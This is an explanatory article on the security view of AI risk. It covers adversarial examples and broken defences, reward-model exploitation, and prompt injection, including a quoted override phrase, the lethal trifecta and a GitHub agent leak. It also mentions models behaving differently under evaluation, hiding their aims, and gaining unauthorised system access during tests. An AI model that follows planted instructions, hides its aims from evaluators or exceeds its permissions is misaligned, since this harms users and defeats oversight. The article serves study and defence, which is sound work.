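# How security practitioners view AI risk: AI safety and adversarial AI security

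## Security and safety as two accounts of how AI systems fail

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm because someone attacks it, or without being attacked at all. The computer security and AI safety communities study these possibilities, and for a long time they worked mostly apart. Security specialists had spent decades defending software against intruders before they turned to machine learning, and they asked who might attack it, how, and how much damage would follow, as they do for any system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) recounts that early AI safety work, from the mid-2000s on, dealt with hypothetical machines far more capable than people and whether anyone could keep them under control.

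Several people and organisations have written about AI risk from a security perspective, and their positions differ. Nicholas Carlini is a researcher known for breaking defences for machine learning models. Simon Willison is a software developer who named the prompt injection attack, and Bruce Schneier is a cryptographer and author. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the country on computer security.

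### The vocabulary

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the systems they interact with, from people who attack or abuse them. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends. Security writers often use "AI safety" more narrowly, for catastrophic risk and misalignment, where a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users do not want.

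Lin and colleagues distinguish the two fields by intent, assigning accidents to safety and attacks to security. They note, however, that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use of AI as a safety problem, so a criminal's request to a chatbot for malware can be classified as either.

Security work usually begins with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Threat modelling has become quite systematic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. One example is an altered image that makes a vision system mistake a stop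 sign for a speed limit sign. The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

Language models introduced new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attack works when an application's model reads untrusted text, such as a web page or an incoming email, and treats it as instructions.

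The older idea of a confused deputy helps explain why that is dangerous. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name. In the 1970s a company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its staff gave a compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

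In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the staff and the user, and nothing in the system kept the two apart. Nobody had broken in, and every line of the code was correct when its programmer wrote it.

### Why the worst case counts

Lin and colleagues explain the difference between chance and malice with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation. If noise on the line has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly not match, and Bob will ask for it again. But if an attacker, Eve, replaces the message with her own and sends it with a correctly computed checksum, Bob's check will pass every time.

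The checksum was a good defence against noise but gave no protection against someone who knew how it worked. To protect their messages from Eve, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, a number that depends on the message and on a secret key that only the two of them hold.

The same thing happens with averages. Suppose a chatbot's filter misses one harmful request in a thousand. That may be good enough for people who make such requests by accident. But if an attacker keeps trying and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, within a thousand attempts, and about 95% within three thousand. Once a prompt works, the one-in-a-thousand figure is irrelevant, because the attacker can reuse that prompt and post it online.

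Ordinary testing estimates the expected loss E[L(x)], where x is an input drawn from normal use. A security analyst wants to know the maximum of L(x) over every input the attacker could produce. The threat model defines this set of inputs. Without a threat model, the maximum is not useful, because no system survives an attacker who can do anything.

Average behaviour still matters. Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety measures can reduce accidental harm quite effectively while remaining weak against adversaries. It is therefore a mistake to offer a reduction in accidental harm as evidence that a system can resist attack.

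Security practitioners do not expect to prevent every attack, either. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) said that developers could never assure complete security against adversaries. It advised them to work out in advance how a spike in the model's error rate would affect the wider system, and warned that they could not rely on the model itself to detect the spike. Whoever runs the system has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after defences are in place, or avoid it, for instance by leaving out the feature that creates it.

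### One leaked file, four causes

Suppose an email assistant built on a language model can read its user's inbox, open files on the company drive and send mail to anyone. It sends a confidential draft contract to a stranger outside the company. This failure could be explained as a security problem or a safety problem.

The stranger may have caused this by hiding an instruction to forward the contract in an email, as white text on a white background, which the assistant read and followed. In that case the assistant, like Tymshare's compiler, used its own access on behalf of someone who had none, here to the company drive.

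Or the assistant made a mistake. The user wanted the file to go to Anna Berg in the legal department, but the assistant picked Anna Bergman, who had once written in to sell office furniture.

A third possibility is that the assistant followed the user's instruction exactly, and that the user, who wrote "send this to everyone on the thread", had forgotten that somebody had copied in an outsider the week before.

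In the last case, suppose that training had rewarded the model for ending conversations quickly, and that the model had learned to give correspondents whatever would end them. When the stranger asked for the contract, the model sent it to end the exchange. The leak served an aim that the developers never wanted the model to have, although no one had planted an instruction and the assistant had not mixed anything up. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with the NCSC and four other agencies, describes a similar case, in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots.

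| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | A remedy for this cause only |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The inbox holds outside text telling the assistant to send the file; removing that text stops the leak in repeated runs | A filter that looks for planted instructions |
| Plain mistake | Most reruns pick the right person; the errors scatter and benefit nobody in particular | Better matching of names to addresses |
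| Badly worded request | A human colleague would have read the same words the same way; clearer wording stops the leak | Teaching users to name their recipients |
| Unwanted aim from training | Leaks recur across inboxes and wordings with no planted text, always where they serve the same end | Changing what training rewards, and retraining |

In practice, the evidence would be less clear-cut than in the table. Investigators would need a complete record of what the model had read and would have to rerun the case many times, because a model can act differently on identical prompts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of this inconsistency, and add that an agent's logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

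The learned aim is the hardest cause to establish. According to the same agencies, agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. Clean test results are therefore weak evidence that the aim is absent, and the assistant's own explanation of the leak is even weaker evidence. The causes can also combine. Lin and colleagues class excessive trust in a model as a safety flaw, and observe that an overly trusting model is easier for an attacker to manipulate.

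If the company's mail server rejects any message from the assistant to an external address, whatever the model produces, the contract stays inside the company in all four cases. Nobody has to work out which case occurred first, because the server blocks the final step, which is the only thing the four causes have in common. The rule has to be enforced outside the model, because a sentence in the assistant's prompt forbidding mail to outsiders would leave the decision to the component that failed.

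An assistant that cannot write to customers is much less useful. The NCSC conceded in 2022 that limiting a model's effect with other components may cap the model's advantages. Even with the rule, the assistant could still send the contract to the wrong colleague, and if it can also load web pages or edit a document that outsiders can open, it could leak the contract through those.

A milder option is to have a person approve each external message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend human approval where errors would have serious consequences, including for data leaving the network, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. But approval works better against some of the four causes than others. An attentive user would probably catch the furniture seller's address, but the user who forgot about the outsider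 on the thread may well forget again when asked to approve the message.

### The 2023 guidelines

Governments endorsed this way of thinking in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published on 27 November 2023. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC blog post of the same day, Claire W links them to the first AI Safety Summit. That summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, had stressed building security into AI from the start. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists endorsing agencies from 18 countries, including every G7 member as well as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. Contributors to the guidelines included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

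The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the signatories, publishes the full text. The text sets three aims for an AI system: to function as intended, be available when needed, and work without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties. These aims correspond to integrity, availability and confidentiality, the three properties that the security field has long used to define its job.

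The advice covers four stages of a system's life. At the design stage, if an AI component can trigger actions such as changing files or sending output to other systems, developers should restrict which actions it can take. This is the rule on the mail server. During development, they should be able to restore their models and data to a known good state after a compromise. When they deploy a model, they should publish a cryptographic hash of its files, a kind of fingerprint that lets others check for tampering. Once the system is running, they should log its inputs, which an investigator of the leaked contract would also ask for first.

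The agencies also make the larger claim that cyber security is a "necessary precondition" for the safety, privacy, fairness and reliability of AI systems. A good argument for this is that someone who can alter a model's files or feed it instructions can undo whatever care went into training it, just as someone who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it however well it drives. But security is not enough to make a system safe. A company could follow all of the guidelines, keep every intruder out, and still deploy the assistant that learned to give away contracts.

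The guidelines contain very little about models that misbehave without an attacker. Under the guidelines, developers should consider the consequences if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", and their monitoring should detect natural data drift, the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate. The ability to "align" a model's outputs appears once, in a list of things to weigh when choosing a model. Safety tests are explicitly out of scope. The reading list at the end includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the Center for AI Safety, so the agencies evidently knew about the wider risks but were writing about security and left the rest to others.

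In their 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC and their partners list goal misalignment and deceptive behaviour as "behaviour risks", next to malicious exploitation. To address these risks, they rely heavily on familiar controls such as narrow permissions, monitoring and human approval, though they also recommend testing agents for loopholes in their goals. Until standards mature, they write, organisations should assume that such systems "may behave unexpectedly" and plan accordingly.

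### The UK code and a renamed institute

The guidelines led to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code published on 31 January. It has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of models and data, to the original four. Developers and operators who adopt it must build systems that withstand unexpected inputs and system failure as well as attacks, and must grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The code states that a higher level of risk "will remain in AI systems" even after the controls are in place. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard adopted that December, uses the same 13 principles.

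On 14 February 2025, two weeks after the code came out, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's new remit as serious risks with security implications: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Bias and freedom of speech were outside the remit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

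The politics of that week probably influenced the name. Fortune (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and described Kyle's announcement as very similar in tone.

"Security" also meant something different here than in the NCSC's guidelines, which are about protecting AI systems from attackers. The institute's job was to protect the country from what people might do with AI, and every example in the announcement involves a human wrongdoer. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore these risks.

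## Nicholas Carlini: from breaking defences to arguing about AI risk

In July 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a short talk at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). He told the alignment researchers in the room that he probably knew less than almost anyone else there about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. He warned that GPT-4 looks aligned because it refuses when a user asks how to end all humans, but it may well answer if the user rewords the question. His own field had spent ten years trying to close a similar gap between ordinary and worst-case behaviour in a much simpler setting, and had not succeeded.

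### Adversarial examples

That simpler setting was image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini's usual example is a photograph of a tabby cat, which a leading classifier recognises with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the same classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

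*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example, for a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y, as an image x′ such that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y.

Attackers find such images with the method that developers use to train models. Training measures the model's error with a loss function L, works out which way to nudge each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss, takes a small step and repeats. This is gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of directions. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and nudges the pixels instead, so as to increase the loss:

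xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the picture back towards the original if it has changed too much. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told the workshop.

A toy classifier shows why such faint changes can matter. It takes the 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour picture, multiplies each by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. Changing every number by 0.03 in a random direction typically shifts the total by only about 0.08, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can make changes that look just as faint but choose each direction so that every change lowers the total, which then falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 4.6.

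Real networks are more complicated, but they also respond differently to random changes than to deliberately chosen ones, so ordinary testing can miss the problem completely. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, a LessWrong essay that compares the image problem to alignment, describes such failures as ubiquitous but "basically impossible to find by chance".

### A record of broken defences

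Carlini admits that a mislabelled cat endangers nobody, but he thinks the problem is informative because researchers kept publishing defences that did not work, even though progress should have been easy. Gradient descent searches for a classifier's mistakes automatically, whereas someone checking a compiled program for bugs has to find them more or less one at a time.

At first, many researchers who proposed defences hardly tried to break them. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine learning conferences and got past every one using only well-known techniques, finding that most of them added no robustness.

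Often a defence had only hidden the gradient. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest values in a layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. The slightest change to the input then makes the output jump, so an attack that follows the gradient fails even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient from a smooth approximation or by using an attack that needs no gradient.

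In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". He partly blamed incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to attack it seriously, because a successful attack leaves them with nothing to publish. Each big conference was also receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers, and too few reviewers could spot a weak test.

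In Vienna he demonstrated how weak a test could be, using SABRE, a defence that a top security conference had accepted for 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the defended classifier was 92% accurate. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack on a sample of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 5%.

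This was the fourth version of SABRE that Carlini had broken. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) recounts the exchange. He broke the first version by removing an unnecessary function that had been hiding the gradient. The SABRE team then added a rounding step not mentioned in their paper, and he got around it. They rewrote the code again, and he broke it by commenting out one line during the attack. He broke the fourth version with the minus sign, and the paper reports 4% accuracy under that attack.

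Carlini raised the objection that it is unfair to judge a field by its worst papers, so he also showed the best accuracy anyone had achieved under attack on CIFAR-10 each year. In 2020 accuracy was rising steadily enough to suggest about 90% by 2024, but it then levelled off. By his count the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years. He allowed that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model and can change any pixel, but the underlying task, such as telling a cat from guacamole, is easy for a five-year-old.

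### What an attacker's failure proves

Carlini argued that attacking a model also helps show whether it will go wrong when nobody is attacking it. If a skilled person deliberately tries to make a model deceive its user and cannot, he said, the model will not discover how to do so by chance, because the attacker could have used any input that chance might produce. In the terms used earlier, the maximum of L(x) over a set of inputs is at least as high as L(x) for any input drawn from that set by chance.

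The logic is sound if an attacker *cannot* succeed, but testers can only observe that an attacker *did not*. Most of the people behind the thirteen defences had tried and failed to break their own work, which reflected the weakness of their attacks more than the strength of the defences. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, April 2026*, describes a paper that plots the success rate of attacks on language models against the computation spent, since an attack that fails on a small budget may work on a larger one. A report that nobody broke a defence is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation the attackers used.

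The input that causes the accident also has to be one the attacker could have tried. Testing a chatbot with ten thousand hostile messages reveals little about how the same model acts forty steps into a task, with access to a full inbox and the company drive.

The argument is weakest for a capable model with an aim of its own, because such a model does not fail at random. It would search for actions that serve its aim, perhaps better than the human tester could. It might also respond to something the tester cannot reproduce. For example, it might behave well until it receives a message with its operator's valid digital signature, which shows that it is no longer being tested. A tester without the signing key could try for years and never see the bad behaviour.

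Testers have the advantage that they can inspect a model's parameters, follow its gradients and restart it as often as they like, which a deployed model usually cannot do to the people and systems around it. If they do all of this and still can't make the model cause harm, that is decent evidence that it won't do so by accident. It is also some evidence that a model with bad aims wouldn't find a way to cause harm, as long as the testers are better at searching than the model is. The question became practical in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests.

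A successful attack on a model is limited evidence of how the model behaves when no one is attacking it. In one well-known jailbreak, a user got a recipe for napalm by asking the model to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story. This showed that the model could produce the recipe, but not that it would ever do so unprompted.

### A goal without a formula

Carlini also warned the workshop that alignment researchers would struggle to tell whether their methods worked. For images, the goal is easy to define, because the altered picture should get the same label as the original. But nobody has a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function would not be enough for an automated attack, which needs a score that changes smoothly as the model gets closer to failing. In practice, attackers maximise the probability that the reply begins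 with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If this search fails, some other wording may still work. Text also consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they could a pixel.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend, because there are far fewer possible prompts than possible images. Carlini agreed that it might be. His concern was that nobody would know. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone in the world could do the same for a language model. (He later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper that puts language model defences to the test.)

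Carlini advised choosing problems that do not contain the adversarial example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose". The mail server that blocks every external message avoids that problem, and anyone can check whether it meets its goal by seeing whether any messages leave the company. Carlini's objection applies most strongly to goals such as honesty, which can't be verified from a server log.

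### FAR.AI and the attacker inside training

FAR.AI had made a related argument from the safety side in March 2023. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* starts from the fact that most plans for aligning a powerful model rely on helper models. A common helper is the reward model, which learns from human ratings to score the main model's answers. The main model is then trained to get high scores.

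If the reward model gives high scores to some bad outputs, training will push the main model towards them, much as gradient descent alters a picture of a cat until a classifier labels it guacamole. This can happen even if the main model has no bad intentions at the start. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This problem fills a gap in Carlini's first argument, because it shows that training can search hard for failures without a human attacker.

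More capable helpers may still have such blind spots. FAR.AI's main evidence is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go should have been a hard case for the attackers, since Go programs are built to withstand an opponent.

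FAR.AI subjectively guessed that there was a 20% chance of someone solving adversarial robustness before AI transformed the economy, a 45% chance of it happening afterwards, and a 35% chance of it never happening. It therefore favoured "fault tolerant" alignment, which assumes that some helper systems will fail. Developers would keep the main model from querying the helpers where possible, and would use several independent checks so that fooling one was not enough. FAR.AI compared this to limiting a program's privileges, which security engineers do so that one bug cannot compromise everything.

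It also listed reasons for doubt. Most adversarial examples look like incompetence, which more capable systems might outgrow, and many mistakes would be harmless, so a system could misclassify some cats and still be safe.

### One spectrum of risk

Carlini had not always worried about what models might do. In 2019 he went as Google's representative to an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2, an early language model, to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but he later decided he had been right for the wrong reasons, because it was harmless through incompetence and the people who worried about its successors had a point. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, admitted that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about the potential of language models. He now thought they might outperform human experts at most intellectual work within three to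 five years, or their progress might level off, and that nobody should rule out either.

He wrote this in March 2025, between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Four days later, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) placed the dangers on a spectrum by how capable a model would have to be to cause them. Mass phishing needed little more than the models of the day. Mass surveillance needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. Further along, one person might build a biological weapon with a model's help. The far end was what he called "Doom", in which AI systems kill everyone or permanently take control.

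Carlini considered Doom strictly less likely than the other harms, and expected it later if it came at all. Causing it would take a very intelligent system with a great deal of freedom to act, and weaker systems would do serious damage first. He concluded that people worried about extinction should start with the nearer harms, which are easier to believe in. Policies against those harms could later be extended to cover extinction.

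The ordering is plausible, but it does not determine how much effort each risk deserves, because a less likely outcome can still have the greater expected harm. It is also unclear how far the policies would extend. For example, phoning customers before making large transfers gives a bank a good defence against phishing, but does not help it detect a model that hides its aims.

Carlini said his argument "falls apart" in a fast takeoff, where only days or weeks separate the first generally capable model from a superhuman one, perhaps because the model rewrites its own code. Society would then have no time to learn from the smaller disasters. He thought this unlikely. He also worried about a slower failure, in which the warnings come in time but governments don't act on them.

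### The power plant and the divided camps

In October 2025 Carlini gave the keynote at a conference for language model researchers, and the following month he published an extended version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025). In it, he tells readers that he works at Anthropic and would gain financially if language models succeeded, and that this should affect how they read him.

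Carlini compared AI to a coal-fired power plant. People who live nearby protest about the soot, while others further away protest about climate change. Both groups want less coal burned, and neither problem makes the other less real. Their opponents are the people who want the electricity regardless of the harm. He argued that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study the risk of extinction should likewise work together, and should try to recruit colleagues who were making models more capable.

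On misalignment, Carlini mostly disagreed with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. But he would not dismiss it as science fiction, because the models of 2025 would have counted as science fiction a decade earlier. He thought critics should answer the book with a proper counterargument. He did not know how to do effective research on misalignment himself, but he encouraged people who did to pursue it.

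He was, however, spending about half his time on risks that he would once have called science fiction. His examples were measuring how well models can automate cyber-attacks and stopping jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. He had moved a long way along his spectrum, but he was still doing a security researcher's work, because both risks involve a human attacker.

Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) objected to the call for unity. Its *Imagining Dystopias* (2025) says that "people who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them" and argues that Carlini wrongly treated the two camps as equally funded and supported. It contends that billionaires who profit from language models pay for much of the work on existential risk, including Anthropic's, while federal cuts were hitting the institutions that study present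 harms.

CNTR gives no figures for the two camps, and it mentions a new $500 million philanthropic programme that might help its own side. But its objection exposes a gap in the power-plant analogy. Carlini's reply to the idea that the camps compete is mainly that people have different skills and cannot simply switch problems. Funders can still move money from one problem to the other, so two groups that agree about coal may compete for the same grant.

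### Models that find vulnerabilities

In the November essay, Carlini predicted that language models would "soon" be able to find and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maintainers. He added that "this will not be a fun world to live in". Eleven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models could now find severe vulnerabilities at scale. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude had found more than 500 of them in well-tested open-source software. Claude had also found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of these as high-severity.

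A year earlier, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini had written that models could obviously cause havoc if they could find zero-days in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and that he preferred to discuss cheap phishing. In March 2026 he told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), that his team had simply pointed models at the core of Linux, asked for crashes, and got them.

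He also explained that the team had started with memory errors because a crash can confirm them automatically. This makes progress easy to measure. He had told the alignment researchers that they would lack such a check.

Models took slightly longer to learn to exploit the flaws, and in the same interview he said that they were not yet very good at it. On 7 April Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, called Anthropic's new model "strikingly capable" at security tasks. In May Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explained that the model could turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason Anthropic had limited access to it instead of releasing it generally. Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

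Carlini's forecast had come true in under five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but outsiders confirmed the main ones. Mozilla accepted the Firefox bugs as real. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a summary carried by OODA Loop, the UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up over its predecessors.

Fixing bugs is slower than finding them. Carlini told the podcast that models were also much worse at it, and that a maintainer who receives 500 proposed fixes still has to read them all. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reported in November that an unreleased Anthropic model had found a flaw, which Google had also found, in the firmware that most servers run on; fixes may take months.

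## Prompt injection as a security flaw: Simon Willison, the NCSC and tests of defences

OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. The weakness comes from the way these models take in text, so every application that uses one has it. Programmers can repair a flaw in firmware by changing the faulty code, even if it takes months, but nobody has found a comparable repair for prompt injection.

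### Instructions and data in one stream

In 2022, a developer could build a translation tool on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 by writing an instruction to translate the following text into French, pasting the customer's text underneath and sending both to the model as one prompt. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he used text containing a command to ignore the directions above and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the developer's instruction included a warning that the text might contain tricks.

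Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), though he stressed in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he didn't discover it. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A careless website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types in the username box, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that makes the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder for the username and supplying the username separately, so the database never runs the username as a command.

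Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately too, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The developer's instruction and the attacker's email are both part of that sequence, so either can affect the prediction.

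Developers can tag text to mark whether it came from the system or the user, but the tags are tokens too. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2026 that models rely heavily on style to identify the source of a text. According to Willison's summary of the research, the team reworded attacks to look less like the text a model associates with a given tag. The meaning stayed the same to a human reader, but the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

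### Why developers dismiss it

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. In March 2024 Willison published a post explaining that the two are different, because a user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker, not the victim.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that developers ignore prompt injection because they confuse it with tricking a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm, which they see as an embarrassment for the company that made the model. But if instructions in an incoming invoice can make an invoicing tool send out customer records, the developer's own customers are harmed. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much here, because forwarding a document is an ordinary request.

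### The lethal trifecta

In the same June 2025 post, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The email assistant that leaked the contract had all three.

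In one case, the security company Invariant Labs tested an official tool for connecting AI agents to GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. The researchers posted a request on a public project, saying that its author deserved more recognition and asking for information about him from all his repositories. The agent read his private repositories too and put what it found, including his plans to move to South America, in a publicly visible proposal. Like Tymshare's compiler, the agent had permission for everything it did.

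Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, and external communication is usually the easiest to remove. Willison listed fourteen earlier leaks of this kind, in products including ChatGPT and Slack, and noted that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the leaks he knew of, usually by blocking the route by which data left the system.

Developers can easily miss a route by which data can leave, though. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* include a case from July 2026 involving Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but had also let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed the exception. A month earlier, OpenAI had released Lockdown Mode, which limits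 ChatGPT's outgoing requests without trying to stop injections from reaching the model. Willison liked it because the limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that can delete files can do damage without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, addresses both risks. It allows an agent working without supervision at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Willison, in his blog series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but pointed out that combining untrustworthy input with the ability to change things can be harmful even without the remaining property. Meta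 then changed the label on its two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

The name annoyed a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI. The commenter wrote that the combination wasn't lethal, and found it disturbing that anyone would use the word as if they had never thought about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things at least as well as people). The person who had posted Willison's definition there agreed that the word might be too strong, but said that security researchers use it colloquially for something that compromises a system beyond repair. Willison was describing a risk to private data, whereas the commenter was thinking of AI that kills people, perhaps everyone. Willison's definition does not depend on how capable the model is, so it implies nothing about that larger danger.

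### Telephones, databases and deputies

In May 2024, Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compared prompt injection to a 1960s trick for making free phone calls. Anyone could do it by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but commands to the telephone switch still travelled on the same channel as voices. The problem lasted until the 1980s, when Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel.

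Schneier thought that nobody could separate the two in a current language model, because its usefulness depends on letting the text it receives change what it does. He expected a researcher to find a way eventually, but by 2025 he sounded more pessimistic. In passages from Willison's *35 posts tagged “bruce-schneier”*, he says that no AI agent is secure against these attacks, and he and Barath Raghavan say that the problem may be unsolvable in today's models.

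David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, agrees about the mechanism but considers the comparison with SQL dangerous. Before writing *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025, he had noticed that experienced web security staff assumed the two attacks were alike. That could lead them to expect an equivalent of parameterised queries, but a model does not distinguish data from instructions, and there is "only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. Tymshare's compiler, for example, needed a way to keep the staff's authority separate from the user's. He argues that nobody can fix a language model in this way.

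The disagreement is mostly about whether to expect a fix. The telephone network and the SQL database were both eventually fixed, so a company that has those examples in mind may release a risky product and wait. If David C is right, the company has to design the product as though no fix will ever come.

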